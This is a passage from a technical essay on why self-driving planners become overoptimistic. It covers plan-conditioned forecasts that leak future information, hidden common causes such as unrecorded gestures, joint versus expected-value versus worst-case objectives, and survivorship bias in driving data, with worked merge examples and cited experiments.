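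Masking the channel doesn't increase distance error, but it removes almost two thirds of the gain in likelihood. This is probably because the two kinds of score measure different things. The distance scores count only the best of six predictions, so a network does well if one of them is close, even if it can't identify which. The likelihood score depends on how much probability the network gives to what people did, so it improves when the network correctly predicts whether the other driver will yield or pass. In a recording, the end of the robot's path is a very good clue to which of these the driver did.

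This creates a problem for anyone who selects a predictor by its accuracy. The recordings come from drivers who reacted to one another, and the best forecast of a recording, given one driver's whole path, is the conditional one. According to Tang and colleagues, a model that produces the conditional forecast will therefore always score higher on such a test than one that produces the interventional forecast. They propose that benchmarks first disqualify any predictor whose later segments contribute more than a small threshold, then compare the accuracy of the rest.

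The paper has no closed-loop test on real traffic. Its collisions occur in a simulation with two cars and a known rule for the human, and its experiments with Trajectron++ use fixed recordings. It shows that an influential predictor had the leak and that masking one channel removed it. How often the leak would cause a planner to make a bad decision is still unknown, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure without online testing.

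### The correction for autoregressive models

Masking a channel works when the designers know where the leak is. Autoregressive models offer a more general correction, because they generate everyone's movements in order of time. Let rₜ be the robot's move at step t, hₜ the moves of the people around it, and eₜ everything that happened before step t. In this kind of model, a move is often a "token", one item from a fixed list of short movements. A typical model treats the moves within one step as independent of each other, given all the earlier ones:

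p(r, h | past) = ∏ₜ p(rₜ | eₜ) · p(hₜ | eₜ)

To condition on a plan R, with moves r̂₁, r̂₂ and so on, we set the robot's moves to those values and divide by the total probability of the plan:

p(h | past, R) = ∏ₜ p(r̂ₜ | eₜ) · p(hₜ | eₜ) / p(R | past)

The product still contains the robot's own factors, p(r̂ₜ | eₜ). Each is the probability that a recorded driver would have made the planned move after seeing what the other people had done. They give more weight to futures in which people made room early, as the weights in the two-car simulation did.

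In practice, engineers often do something simpler. They let the model generate a move for everyone, overwrite the robot's token with the one from the plan, and go on to the next step. A set of human moves h then comes up with probability

∏ₜ p(hₜ | eₜ)

The robot's factors have dropped out because the software never uses the probability of the token it writes in. This is the same deletion that turned 0.79 into 0.3, so overwriting gives p(h | past, do(R)) under the model. In the merge example, the model first generates the other driver's move, and the driver slows in 30 percent of runs. The software then writes in "go". To get 79 percent, the software would have to weight the runs where the driver slows by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1.

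The terminology is confusing. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) overwrites the robot's tokens in this way but calls it "exact conditioning". Tang and colleagues had already noticed a similar mismatch in earlier work. Several groups had found exact conditioning too hard to compute, so they tried to approximate the conditional forecast by forcing the robot's actions in a joint model, and in effect carried out the intervention.

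Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023) compared forecasts with and without the leak inside one model, MotionLM, an autoregressive predictor from Waymo that works in half-second steps. It assumes that road users' moves within a step are independent, which is reasonable because a driver generally needs at least half a second to lift off the accelerator after the car ahead brakes. The researchers fixed one road user's path and forecast another's. In the "temporally causal" setting, the forecast at each step could depend only on earlier parts of the fixed path. In the "acausal" setting, it could depend on the whole path at every step.

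Compared with forecasts made without the path, causal conditioning raised a precision score by 3.7 percent and acausal conditioning raised it by 8.2 percent. The score rewards confidence in forecasts that turn out to be close. More than half of the acausal gain therefore depended on access to the future. Seff and colleagues attribute the better acausal scores largely to forecasts that make no sense as reactions.

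Their clearest example has one car following another at a steady speed. They fixed the path of the car behind so that it braked to a stop. Causal conditioning predicted that the car in front would drive on, while acausal conditioning predicted that it would stop too. In recordings, cars in a line tend to stop together, but usually because the one in front stopped first. The same mistake could cause a collision when a self-driving car is waiting behind a stationary vehicle. If its planner considers moving forward, the model will predict that the vehicle ahead also moves, because in recordings drivers move off when the vehicle ahead does. The plan would therefore look safe, and the car would drive into the vehicle in front.

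Seff and colleagues note that the acausal setting resembles the method of Tolstaya and colleagues, whose network receives the complete plan before it makes a forecast. Some of the 10 percent reduction in error that Tolstaya and colleagues reported probably comes from the leak. We can't tell how much from the comparison in MotionLM, because the two models differ in many other ways.

The rules of Waymo's public competition for traffic simulators impose a similar separation. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) requires each entry to consist of a policy for the self-driving car and a separate model of everyone else. Ten times a second, both receive what has happened so far and produce the next positions, and neither has access to what the other is about to do. An entry that generates each road user's entire future from the starting scene is invalid. According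 to the competition page, Waymo's *sim agents*, the model of the surroundings should in principle work with new releases of the car's driving model. This effectively requires interventional forecasts, because a new release is a new rule for choosing the robot's moves. The separation lets users swap the driving software, but the competition scores entries on how well they reproduce recorded traffic, which doesn't test whether the simulated people would respond realistically after a swap.

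### The unrecorded gesture

The main objection to this diagnosis as a complete account is that respecting the order of time doesn't remove the error. In another version of the merge example, the other driver may wave instead of slowing early, and does so with probability 0.3. The merging driver goes in 90 percent of cases after a wave and in 10 percent without one. The other driver then slows to let the merging car in if and only if they waved. The recording includes the positions and speeds of both cars but not the wave.

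The other driver still yields in 27 of the 34 merges in which the merging driver goes, or 79 percent, but would yield in 30 percent of cases if a robot went without regard to gestures. The planner therefore still expects 3.8 and gets −11 on average.

This time no information about later moves leaks into earlier forecasts. The merging driver goes first and the other driver slows afterwards, so a model that generates moves in the right order will learn that the other driver yields 79 percent of the time when the merging driver goes. Overwriting the robot's token doesn't correct the error, because it removes the factor for the robot's own move, and the error is now in the factor for the other driver's response, which the model learned from merging drivers who could see the wave. The Shapley test wouldn't detect the error either, since later parts of the plan contribute nothing to earlier forecasts.

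The wave is a hidden common cause, something that affected both drivers but is not among the predictor's inputs. If g stands for whether there was a wave, the two forecasts are

p(yields | go) = Σ_g p(yields | go, g) · p(g | go)

p(yields | do(go)) = Σ_g p(yields | go, g) · p(g)

The conditional and interventional forecasts differ only in how they weight merges with and without a wave. The conditional forecast uses the mixture found in cases where human drivers merged, and the interventional forecast uses the mixture that the robot will meet. Eye contact, a flash of the headlights, or a traffic light whose state the predictor doesn't receive could have the same effect as the wave. The conditional forecast could also be too pessimistic. If rush-hour traffic makes merging drivers pushier and everyone else less willing to yield, recordings of people pushing in will understate how often others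 yield at calmer times. But drivers mostly merge when others seem likely to yield, so optimism is probably more common.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the same error in models that imitate an expert. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the choices and results, but not on what the expert knew, learns that whoever opens a box finds the prize. When the model picks a box itself, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half. The model treats its own choice as evidence about where the prize is, an error the paper calls self-delusion.

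The delusion can build up over several steps, because a robot that replans adds its own recent movement to the history that the predictor receives. Suppose the merging driver edges forward in stages, each with a 90 percent chance after a wave and a 10 percent chance without one. The forecast of yielding is 79 percent after one stage and 97 percent (0.243 / 0.250) after two, although the robot has learned nothing new about the other driver. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where other observations reveal the hidden cause. In traffic, a driver who is going to yield usually starts to slow, so a robot that can still stop has some protection.

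More recordings of the same kind would not solve the problem. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a demonstrator sees a fair coin flip that the recordings leave out, and acts on heads but not on tails. In the first world the action causes the outcome, while in the second the coin causes it and the action has no effect. Both worlds produce identical recordings, half containing both the action and the outcome and half containing neither. But if someone forces the action, the outcome follows every time in the first world and only half the time in the second. Similarly, drivers might yield because a car pushes in, or they might decide to yield beforehand and wave the car through. If the recordings leave out the wave, the two cases could look the same.

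### When the two forecasts agree

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, set out conditions under which a forecast learned from recordings equals the interventional one. They study robot arms that move objects, but the reasoning applies to any recorded action. There must be no hidden common cause, so once we know the predictor's inputs, the recorded driver's choice must carry no further information about how other people would respond to each plan. Every plan the planner considers must have some chance of occurring in the recorded situation, or the data contain no evidence about it. Finally, replacing the driver's choice must change nothing else, a condition that could fail if people treat a driverless car differently.

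For the proof, let u stand for everything relevant that the predictor doesn't receive. The conditional forecast averages people's responses over p(u | past, R), and the interventional forecast averages the same responses over p(u | past). If the recorded driver chose using only the past, R carries no further information about u, so the two distributions are the same and so are the forecasts. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for driving world models, which generate video of what would follow a maneuver. Conditioning matches intervening only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the history contains.

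Yang and colleagues distinguish hidden common causes from facts that are merely unknown. Another driver's patience affects whether they yield, and no predictor can observe it directly. If the merging drivers in the recordings couldn't judge it either, it didn't influence their choices, and the conditional forecast averages over it correctly. But if a merging driver could see that the other driver was looking down at a phone and the predictor can't, the phone is a hidden common cause, because it could affect what both drivers did. The predictor therefore needs to know whatever the recorded merging drivers acted on, but not everything about the other driver.

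An obvious remedy is to record more of what drivers see. If the predictor's input included the wave, it would forecast yielding only after a wave, and conditioning would do no harm. The network of Tolstaya and colleagues uses positions, movements, lane markings and turn signals, so it could not use a gesture. Even with cameras, engineers would have to anticipate which signals matter or rely on the network to learn them.

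### Evidence from actions that nobody chose

Another remedy is to collect data in which something other than the driver's judgment determines the action. Ma and colleagues list controlled experiments, natural experiments and interactive simulation among the possible sources. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), each agent takes a random action, independent of its hidden intentions, with probability σ and otherwise follows its usual policy.

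In the merge example, suppose the driver decides whether to go by flipping a fair coin half the time. The chance of going is then 70 percent after a wave and 30 percent without one, and the conditional forecast of yielding falls from 79 to 50 percent. That is still above the true 30 percent, which the forecast reaches only if every choice is random, or if the researchers know which choices were random and train on those alone. Making random choices on a public road would mean pushing into traffic on a coin flip, which no company is likely to do.

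Testing actions in a simulator would harm nobody. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the complete state of a simulation and run it forward twice, once with an action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. They then train a world model to predict the difference between the two outcomes. In tests with simulated robots that push objects, the model's error in predicting the physical effects of actions was 13.5 percent lower than that of a model trained on the same runs without comparing them.

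A simulator can give a sound answer for a pushed block because the physics is well enough understood. In traffic, the designers must also simulate the people. If they train the simulated drivers on recordings that omit the wave, those drivers will yield 79 percent of the time to any car that goes, and the paired runs will reproduce the error.

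## The view that the planner treats other people's choices as its own

A planner can be too optimistic even when its predictor is right. Suppose engineers have removed the future leak and the hidden common causes, so that the predictor gives a correct interventional forecast for every candidate plan. If the planner then searches over everyone's movements at once and keeps the highest-scoring combination, it selects the other driver's braking just as it selects the robot's acceleration, even though the robot controls only its own car. Researchers who hold this view would leave the predictor alone and change what the planner maximizes.

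### Three objectives

Take the earlier merge in which some drivers brake for a car that pushes in, so that 65 percent would yield if the robot went. Going is worth 10 if the other driver yields and −20 if not, and waiting is worth 0. A joint objective picks the best pair of a robot plan and a human future, out of all the pairs that the predictor treats as possible:

max_R max_H u(R, H)

An expected-value objective averages over the human futures before it picks a plan:

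max_R Σ_H p(H | past, do(R)) · u(R, H)

A worst-case objective judges each plan by the least favorable response in P(R), the set of responses to R that the predictor treats as plausible:

max_R min_{H in P(R)} u(R, H)

The table gives the value that each objective assigns to going, in this merge and in one where 90 percent of drivers would yield.

| Objective | 65 percent would yield | 90 percent would yield |
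|---|---|---|
| Joint | 10, so go | 10, so go |
| Expected value | −0.5, so wait | 7, so go |
| Worst case | −20, so wait | −20, so wait |

Because the predictor is correct, the expected values are also the true averages, so the joint planner's optimism is 10.5 in the first merge and 3 in the second. It happens to make the right decision in the second merge, but it would go even if only one driver in a hundred yielded.

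A joint planner can guard against such long shots by adding the logarithm of each combination's probability, or some other score for how probable it is, to the combination's value. The logarithm is the usual choice, but the penalty it imposes can be too small. If one driver in a hundred yields, the logarithm subtracts 4.6 from the value of 10, and the planner still goes. The other 99 drivers affect the result only through that 4.6, because the calculation leaves out the loss of 20 that each of them would cause.

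The planner of Sadigh and colleagues also relies on a single human response to each plan, but it doesn't make this particular error because it computes the response that is best for the human. A joint objective selects the response that is best for the robot.

### Lucky outcomes and good actions

In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) found the error in two methods that learn to act from recordings. Trajectory Transformer generates sequences of situations, actions and rewards much as a language model generates text, and a search keeps the sequences with the highest predicted total reward, or return. Decision Transformer takes a desired return and outputs the action that tended to precede such a return in the recordings.

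Their example has five states. From the starting state, action 1 leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth −10. Action 2 leads with equal probability to a state worth 6 or a state worth 4. Action 2 is better both on average (5 versus 0) and in the worst case (4 versus −10). A search for the best sequence compares all four outcomes and picks action 1 because 10 is the highest. Decision Transformer also picks action 1 if asked for a return of 10, because action 2 never produced one. Both methods can make this mistake even with a perfect model of the environment.

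The same mistake appears in a well-known theory that treats planning as a kind of inference. The planner assumes that things will turn out well and works out which actions would then have been likely. According to the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), exact inference gives an action the value

Q = r + log E[exp(V)]

where r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the state that follows, and E averages over the states that could follow. In the five-state example, action 1 gets log(½e¹⁰ + ½e⁻¹⁰) = 9.3 and action 2 gets log(½e⁶ + ½e⁴) = 5.4. The exponential makes the best outcome dominate the average. In effect, the inference raises the probability of the good state after action 1 from 50 percent to more than 99.9999 percent.

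The tutorial traces this to an assumption that the agent can influence what the world does, at a price for each departure from the true probabilities. In traffic, the "world" includes other drivers, so the robot would be choosing partly on their behalf. The proposed correction holds the world's probabilities fixed and infers only the agent's actions, which restores the ordinary average over outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats both the diagnosis and the correction, and gives a version of the formula with a temperature τ:

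Q = r + τ log E[exp(V/τ)]

A high temperature brings the value closer to the plain average. In the five-state example, the planner prefers action 1 at any temperature below about 8.

Whether a planner is optimistic depends on whether it averages over people's reactions before or after taking exponentials. The planner of Mustafa and colleagues averages first and uses exponentials only to weight the robot's own candidate plans against one another, so it doesn't give extra weight to reactions that suit the robot.

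*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) independently showed that more data would not help a method that bases its choices on which actions preceded good outcomes. In one of its examples, a safe action always returns 1, while a gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. If the recordings contain both equally often, the gamble accounts for a third of the recordings with a return of 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many recordings it learns from.

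A correction called ESPER groups the recordings so that a recording's group gives no information about its luck, then labels each recording with its group's average return. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in a gambling task, from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four. Connect Four is the closest of the three to traffic, because its uncertainty comes from another player's moves.

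### Separate models for the robot and its surroundings

Villaflor and colleagues proposed SPLT Transformer, a planner that uses one network for the robot's policy (how it chooses actions) and another for everything around it. Each network receives a latent variable, a short code of up to four binary digits that stays the same over the planning horizon. One policy code might correspond to following the car ahead closely and another to hanging back, while different world codes might correspond to an oncoming car going straight or turning. The networks learn to use the codes for whatever varies between recordings, without anyone assigning the meanings.

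With four digits each, there are 16 policy codes and 16 world codes, or at most 256 combinations. For policy code i and world code j, the two networks take turns generating the next action and what follows it, and this produces a predicted return Rᵢⱼ. The planner then chooses the policy code that gives

maxᵢ minⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Since each code lasts for the whole horizon, the number of combinations doesn't grow with the length of the plan. The driving experiments used five digits in total, so the planner compared only 32 combinations.

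In the first experiment, the robot's car follows another car along a straight road. Half the time, the car ahead brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-meter mark. Otherwise it speeds up and keeps going. The robot can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance traveled during a run of up to 10 seconds and loses 100 if it crashes. The training recordings came from simulated drivers of varying aggressiveness, some of whom crashed.

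SPLT Transformer finished every run without a crash, and its average return of 78.5 was almost the same as that of the best controller used to produce the recordings. Decision Transformer, conditioned on the highest return in the data, crashed every time the car ahead braked, so it succeeded in 50 percent of runs and had an average return of 28.5. A network that just imitated the recordings never crashed, but its average return was only 58.0.

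The strongest evidence for the diagnosis is an experiment in the appendix to Villaflor and colleagues' paper. They kept SPLT Transformer's trained networks but replaced the minimum over world codes with a maximum, which made it a joint planner. Its success rate fell from 100 to 69 percent and its average return to 46.6. Both versions used the same predictor, so the extra crashes came from the search.

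The experiment did not include a version that averages over the world codes. Such a version would probably have kept its distance too, because SPLT Transformer, which was cautious, earned much more on average than Decision Transformer, which drove on regardless. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the joint objective, but it gives little reason to prefer planning for the worst case to planning for the average.

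Two larger experiments used CARLA, an open driving simulator. NoCrash has routes through a town with dense traffic, and Villaflor and colleagues tested the planners in a town that was not in the training data. The CARLA Leaderboard adds lane changes and highway driving, and its score combines route completion, collisions and traffic violations.

| Method | Braking car, success (%) | NoCrash, success (%) | Leaderboard, score |
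|---|---|---|---|
| SPLT Transformer | 100 | 96.3 | 68.5 |
| Imitation | 100 | 95.3 | 51.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 100 | 89.0 | 55.7 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 50 | 92.0 | 63.4 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned return | 100 | 96.0 | 70.4 |
| IQL | 100 | 99.0 | 66.5 |

IQL, or implicit Q-learning, beat SPLT Transformer on NoCrash. It learns cautious estimates of how good each action is and imitates the better ones, without generating futures, so a worst-case search is evidently not the only way to drive safely in these tests. A Decision Transformer with a hand-tuned target return did slightly better than SPLT Transformer on the Leaderboard. Villaflor and colleagues object that the best target was fairly arbitrary and would be hard to find without trying the car in the test conditions, a reasonable objection for a real car.

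The CARLA results are also noisy. The Leaderboard score of the Decision Transformer that aimed for the highest return had a standard deviation of 13.4 across three training runs. That version had 1.7 collisions per kilometer, slightly fewer than SPLT Transformer's 1.9, so its collision rate there is not evidence that it drove too optimistically.

### Three ways to turn left

The car ahead in the braking test follows its script whatever the robot does. A person who may respond to the robot is a more relevant case for driving. Rhinehart, He and colleagues tested this case in 2021, in *Contingencies from Observations*. In one of their three CARLA scenarios, the robot tries to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the robot starts to enter the intersection, the other driver may or may not yield. The robot completes the turn if the driver yields and waits otherwise.

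They trained a single autoregressive model to forecast both cars, and built planners that use it differently. The joint planner chooses the robot's path and the human's path together, to maximize

closeness to the goal + constraints + log p(R, H | past)

where the constraints penalize outcomes that the designer has ruled out. The second planner chooses only a rule for how the robot will respond to what it observes, and maximizes the average of the same terms over random draws of the human's behavior. A third planner averages over human paths but chooses one fixed path for the robot and ignores the robot's influence on the human. Rhinehart and colleagues gave this third planner the paths from their own scripts instead of learned forecasts, to show how well it could do with a perfect model.

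Each planner had 30 trials per scenario. In each cell below, the first number is how many trials ended with the robot reaching its goal. The second is how many of those it completed as quickly as an expert and without a near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30, 9 | 29, 12 | 23, 9 |
| Ignores its influence | 30, 0 | 30, 0 | 30, 0 |
| Adapts to the response | 29, 28 | 27, 27 | 27, 27 |

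The joint planner's near-collisions in the left turn came from trying to cross quickly whether or not the other driver yielded. Missing data can't easily explain this, because the training recordings included drivers who refused to yield, and in some of them the robot's car completed the turn anyway. The planner that ignored its influence on the other driver waited outside the intersection until the other car had passed. It was safe but never quick, even when the other driver would have let it through.

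Rhinehart and colleagues also tested a planner that used a different learned predictor, MFP, and picked the best of 25 combinations of robot and human paths. It too reached the left-turn goal in 30 trials, 9 of them quickly and safely. This makes it less likely that a quirk of one model caused the joint planner's failures.

The planner that adapts does well partly because it can gather information before it commits. In the merge where 65 percent of drivers yield, suppose the robot can edge forward, at a penalty of 1, and see what the other driver does. It goes if they yield and stops if they don't, so this plan is worth 0.65 × 10 − 1 = 5.5, compared with −0.5 for committing to go and 0 for waiting. Rhinehart and colleagues prove more generally that if the model is correct and observing carries no penalty, a planner that can adapt its later moves does at least as well as one that fixes them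 in advance.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the successful planner differs from the joint one in two ways: it averages over the human's responses, and it adapts to them. The comparison did not include a planner that takes the robot's influence into account, averages over the responses, and then commits to a fixed path. The results show that the joint objective was dangerous in these scenarios, but not how much of the improvement came from averaging alone.

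The human drivers were scripted too, and each scenario had only one. How often the joint planner nearly collided depended on these scripts, and it would have had few near-collisions if nearly every driver had yielded. The scripted drivers also revealed their decision early enough for the robot to stop. Real drivers sometimes hesitate or change their minds, which would make adapting harder.

### Worst cases and the frozen robot

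A worst-case planner that considers every physically possible response would bring back the problem of the frozen robot. It would almost never merge, because any driver could accelerate into the gap, and it might not even edge forward. In the example above, it would wait, because waiting is worth 0 and edging forward is worth −1 if the other driver refuses.

Villaflor and colleagues use chess as an example of a setting where a planner needs to treat the other side's moves separately from its own. They cite a finding that a planner that treated its opponent as an unknown part of the environment played far worse than one that assumed an adversary. But assuming an adversary makes more sense in chess, where the opponent is trying to win, than at an on-ramp, where most drivers want to avoid a collision as much as the robot's designers do.

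The usual reply is that the worst case covers only plausible responses. SPLT Transformer takes the minimum over world codes learned from recordings, so those codes shouldn't include a driver who deliberately rams the robot unless the recordings do. It also did not freeze in its tests. Behind the braking car, its reward was almost as high as the best controller's, and on NoCrash it averaged 2.71 meters per second, compared with 2.51 for imitation.

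However, these are fairly easy tests of the reply. The braking car never responds to the robot, and in NoCrash the only other vehicle the robot observes is the one directly ahead. Progress depends mostly on how closely the robot follows, and rarely on whether someone makes room. The experiments don't show whether the same planner would get through a dense merge.

There is also the problem of deciding which responses are plausible. Once a response has its own world code, the planner ignores how probable it is. Suppose 99 percent of drivers would yield. Going is then worth 9.7 on average, but if one of the codes represents the remaining 1 percent, the worst case is −20 and the robot waits. If no code represents them, the robot goes as though they didn't exist. Designers could make the choice explicit by including only responses above some probability ε:

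P(R) = { H : p(H | past, do(R)) ≥ ε }

With ε at 5 percent, the robot would go when 99 percent of drivers yield and wait when 90 percent do. SPLT Transformer has no such threshold, so whether the robot goes or waits depends indirectly on the number of codes and how training allocates them.

Worst-case planning is also sensitive to bad forecasts, because one overly pessimistic forecast can rule out a good plan. Rhinehart and colleagues tried this approach with MFP, judging each robot path by the worst of five forecasts for the other car. They found the planner highly sensitive to noise in the predictions. It often steered the car into situations unlike those in the training data, where the forecasts became even less reliable, so they reported results only for the version that picks the best combination of path and forecast.

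On the other hand, a worst-case planner can tolerate a predictor that gets the probabilities wrong. In the earlier merge where the other driver slows first, a plan-conditioned predictor puts the chance of yielding at 79 percent when the true figure is 30. An expected-value planner goes ahead based on that forecast, but a worst-case planner waits because the forecast still leaves a 21 percent chance that the driver won't yield. A joint planner would go ahead at either figure, so correcting the predictor as Tang and colleagues propose would not change its decision.

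Designers can also make an expected-value planner more cautious by raising the penalty for a collision. With a penalty of 20, the robot goes when the chance that the other person yields is above two thirds, but with a penalty of 990, that chance must be above 99 percent. The planner still uses the probabilities, but its decision then depends heavily on whether the predictor can distinguish a 99 percent chance from a 98 percent one, which is hard to learn from recordings in which refusals are rare.

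### What later planners maximize

Two years after SPLT Transformer, its lead author and a partly different group switched to expected values. In *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a planner that considers eight broad behaviors for the robot. It generates eight random futures for each behavior, with the other cars reacting step by step, then picks the behavior with the highest average reward. The planner takes up to 100 other vehicles into account, whereas they note that the tests in *Contingencies from Observations* involved only one.

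They tested the planner on 200 merges in dense simulated traffic. It succeeded in 96.5 percent of them and got stuck in 2.2 percent. When they fixed the forecasts of the other cars in advance, so that the forecast cars could not react to the robot, success fell to 78.3 percent and the robot got stuck in 20.5 percent. Crashes made up the rest, a little over 1 percent in both cases. Allowing for people's reactions made the robot drive much less cautiously, with no clear increase in crashes. The other cars ran on CARLA's traffic software, which tries to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles, so this result may not hold among less accommodating drivers.

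The paper doesn't compare the average with the worst case on the same model, so the value of the switch is unknown. An average over only eight samples is also rough. If one driver in ten refuses to yield, eight independent samples will contain no refusal 43 percent of the time, and the planner will then rate the merge as safe. The planner draws new samples at every step, so it has more chances to detect the risk before it fully commits.

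The 2026 planner of Mustafa and colleagues also minimizes an expected cost, but other researchers still generate everyone's future motion together. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes joint prediction and planning as increasingly popular. The planner in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), for example, produces paths for the robot's car and its nearest neighbors in a single process that gradually turns random noise into trajectories. Designers can steer this process toward safer or more comfortable driving.

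If a joint model is accurate and the software does not steer its samples, the people in them give way about as often as the people in the recordings did. Joint generation can become optimistic when the software steers the samples toward futures that suit the robot, because it may then change the people's predicted behavior as well as the robot's.

The formulas in Wu and Yu (2026), in *JPPD*, illustrate how this could happen. Their planner generates paths for a robot and the pedestrians around it, and in the later stages of generation it adjusts the sample to reduce a safety cost. Part of that cost rises when the robot's position x comes too close to a pedestrian's position o. The adjustment follows the gradient of the cost with respect to the whole sample, which includes both positions. Since the distance ‖x − o‖ grows equally fast whichever of the two moves away, this part of the cost pushes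 both equally hard. If the pair needs another 20 centimeters of clearance, the adjustment alone would move each of them by 10 centimeters, but nothing tells the real pedestrian to move.

The effect may be small in practice, because the rest of the model pulls the sample back toward realistic paths and the robot replans after each short segment. Wu and Yu report fewer dangerous outcomes, both in simulation and on a real robot, than with a planner that forecasts before it plans. Applying the nudge only to the robot's path would stop it from directly changing the pedestrians' predicted paths. The predicted pedestrians could still move aside, but only as far as the model predicts they would in reaction to the robot.

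## The view that the training data leave out bad outcomes and unusual plans

A planner can average over people's reactions correctly and still be too optimistic if its predictor learned from recordings that lack bad outcomes and unusual plans. Recorded conflicts almost always end safely, so the predictor learns that someone always makes room, and its forecasts are too favorable. Planners also evaluate plans that no recorded driver followed, and the forecasts for these are guesses that can be wrong in either direction. A planner that searches for the best-looking plan tends to pick plans whose forecasts are too favorable.

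### Conflicts that end safely

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that driving datasets contain almost no collisions because collisions are rare, staging many of them would be unacceptably risky, and the drivers who record the data usually resolve conflicts before they become dangerous. A model trained on these data therefore learns about dangerous situations only from those that ended well, which is a survivorship bias.

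The missing collisions hardly affect a model's average accuracy. Suppose that in 100 of 100,000 merges, both cars keep coming until they are less than a second from colliding. Sixty of these merges end in a collision and 40 in a narrow escape. If the dataset omits the collisions, the model's estimate of the overall collision rate is too low by only 0.06 percentage points. But when both cars keep coming that long, the model will predict no collisions, although the true rate is 60 percent.

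A recorded merge may also end safely because the merging driver gave up the plan. For example, the other driver may refuse to yield, so the merging driver brakes. When a planner evaluates a plan in which the robot keeps going, it rules out the braking that prevented this collision. A model with no examples of collisions may then predict that the other driver will yield.

Designers can add to the bias through the way they train a predictor. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) trains a plan-conditioned predictor with a penalty for any forecast in which someone collides with the robot as it follows its plan. The penalty is reasonable for recorded plans, because people rarely hit the car that recorded the data. But the trained network may also predict that people will get out of the way when the robot's plan is reckless.

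### A test on real accidents

The 2026 study tested whether driving world models could generate a collision that was about to happen. The researchers chose 100 dashcam recordings of collisions involving the camera car and started the models about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one frame and the path the camera car went on to follow, but no information about how anyone else would move. Human reviewers then judged whether each generated video contained a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

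The study compared two existing models, Vista and GEM, with a new "neutral world model". The researchers trained the new model on videos of ordinary city driving and accidents, with crash clips making up 41 percent of the training samples. They also gave extra weight to the parts of each image that contained other road users, because these parts are often small and would otherwise have little influence on training compared with the background.

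Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9 of the 100 scenes, GEM in 12 and the new model in 86. Vista and GEM missed even more collisions from earlier starting points. Uncertainty about the distant future can't explain their poor results at half a second. It is less clear how much of the new model's advantage came from the accident videos, because the comparison did not include a version trained without them.

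Most of the failures were general errors about motion and did not involve people reacting. Most commonly, the generated car left its intended path, for example by slowing before the conflict. It was also common for the gap between the vehicles to stop closing, because they moved at similar speeds or the video froze. Together, these two failures accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes for both Vista and GEM. In roughly another quarter, the other road user faded out of the picture or changed speed or direction to avoid the collision. Only a change of speed or direction clearly shows someone giving way. Some cases are debatable, such as a rear-end collision that Vista avoided by having the car ahead keep pace with the camera car.

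The generated car may have slowed because drivers in the recordings usually brake in that position. That would be a serious problem for a planner, because it would be scoring a different plan from the one it was about to carry out. But it wouldn't be evidence that the model overestimates how readily other people yield. Half a second before impact is also too late to learn much about yielding, given how long drivers take to react.

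The researchers checked whether the new model had learned to generate crashes everywhere. On 50 routine clips from the accident collection, it generated a false collision in 8 percent, compared with 2 percent each for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes, no model exceeded 1 percent. The 8 percent is only four clips, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 19 percent.

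They then used the generated videos to choose between plans. They selected 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM in which two driving systems had each proposed a path, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. Paths chosen with Vista's videos scored 0.637 on average, and those chosen with the new model's videos scored 0.783. Always picking the better path would have given 0.959. These averages imply that the new model led to the better choice roughly four times in five. However, the other vehicles in NAVSIM don't react to the chosen path, so the test didn't measure whether other drivers would have made room.

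The last experiment used a research van in Wisconsin and a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which the team pulled across the road in six trials. A human drove the van, and the team afterwards used each model to choose between continuing and braking at 60 moments from the recordings. In the 30 moments before the dummy began to cross, Vista led to the right choice every time and the new model in 90 percent of cases. The new model's three errors were all decisions to brake just before the crossing began. Once the dummy was crossing, the new model led to braking every time, but Vista in only 30 percent of cases. In one example, the dummy stayed at a nearly constant distance in Vista's video as the van drove toward it.

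This is useful evidence that a model trained on accidents can transfer to new footage, but the 60 moments come from only six crossings, and the dummy could not hesitate, step back or wave the van through. None of these experiments measures how often a model wrongly expects people to yield to a plan, so they support that part of the diagnosis only indirectly.

### Plans that no recorded driver followed

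Even a complete record of collisions would cover only the plans that drivers carried out. For any other plan, the predictor has to extrapolate.

Suppose recorded drivers merged into gaps of 20, 30 and 40 meters, and the other driver yielded in 85, 90 and 95 percent of cases. A planner then evaluates a merge into an 8-meter gap. One network might extend the linear trend and predict a 79 percent chance that the other driver yields. Another might fit the recordings equally well but predict 20 percent, for instance because it has learned that a driver that close has no time to brake. Testing on held-back recordings could not distinguish the two networks, because none of the recordings contains an 8-meter gap.

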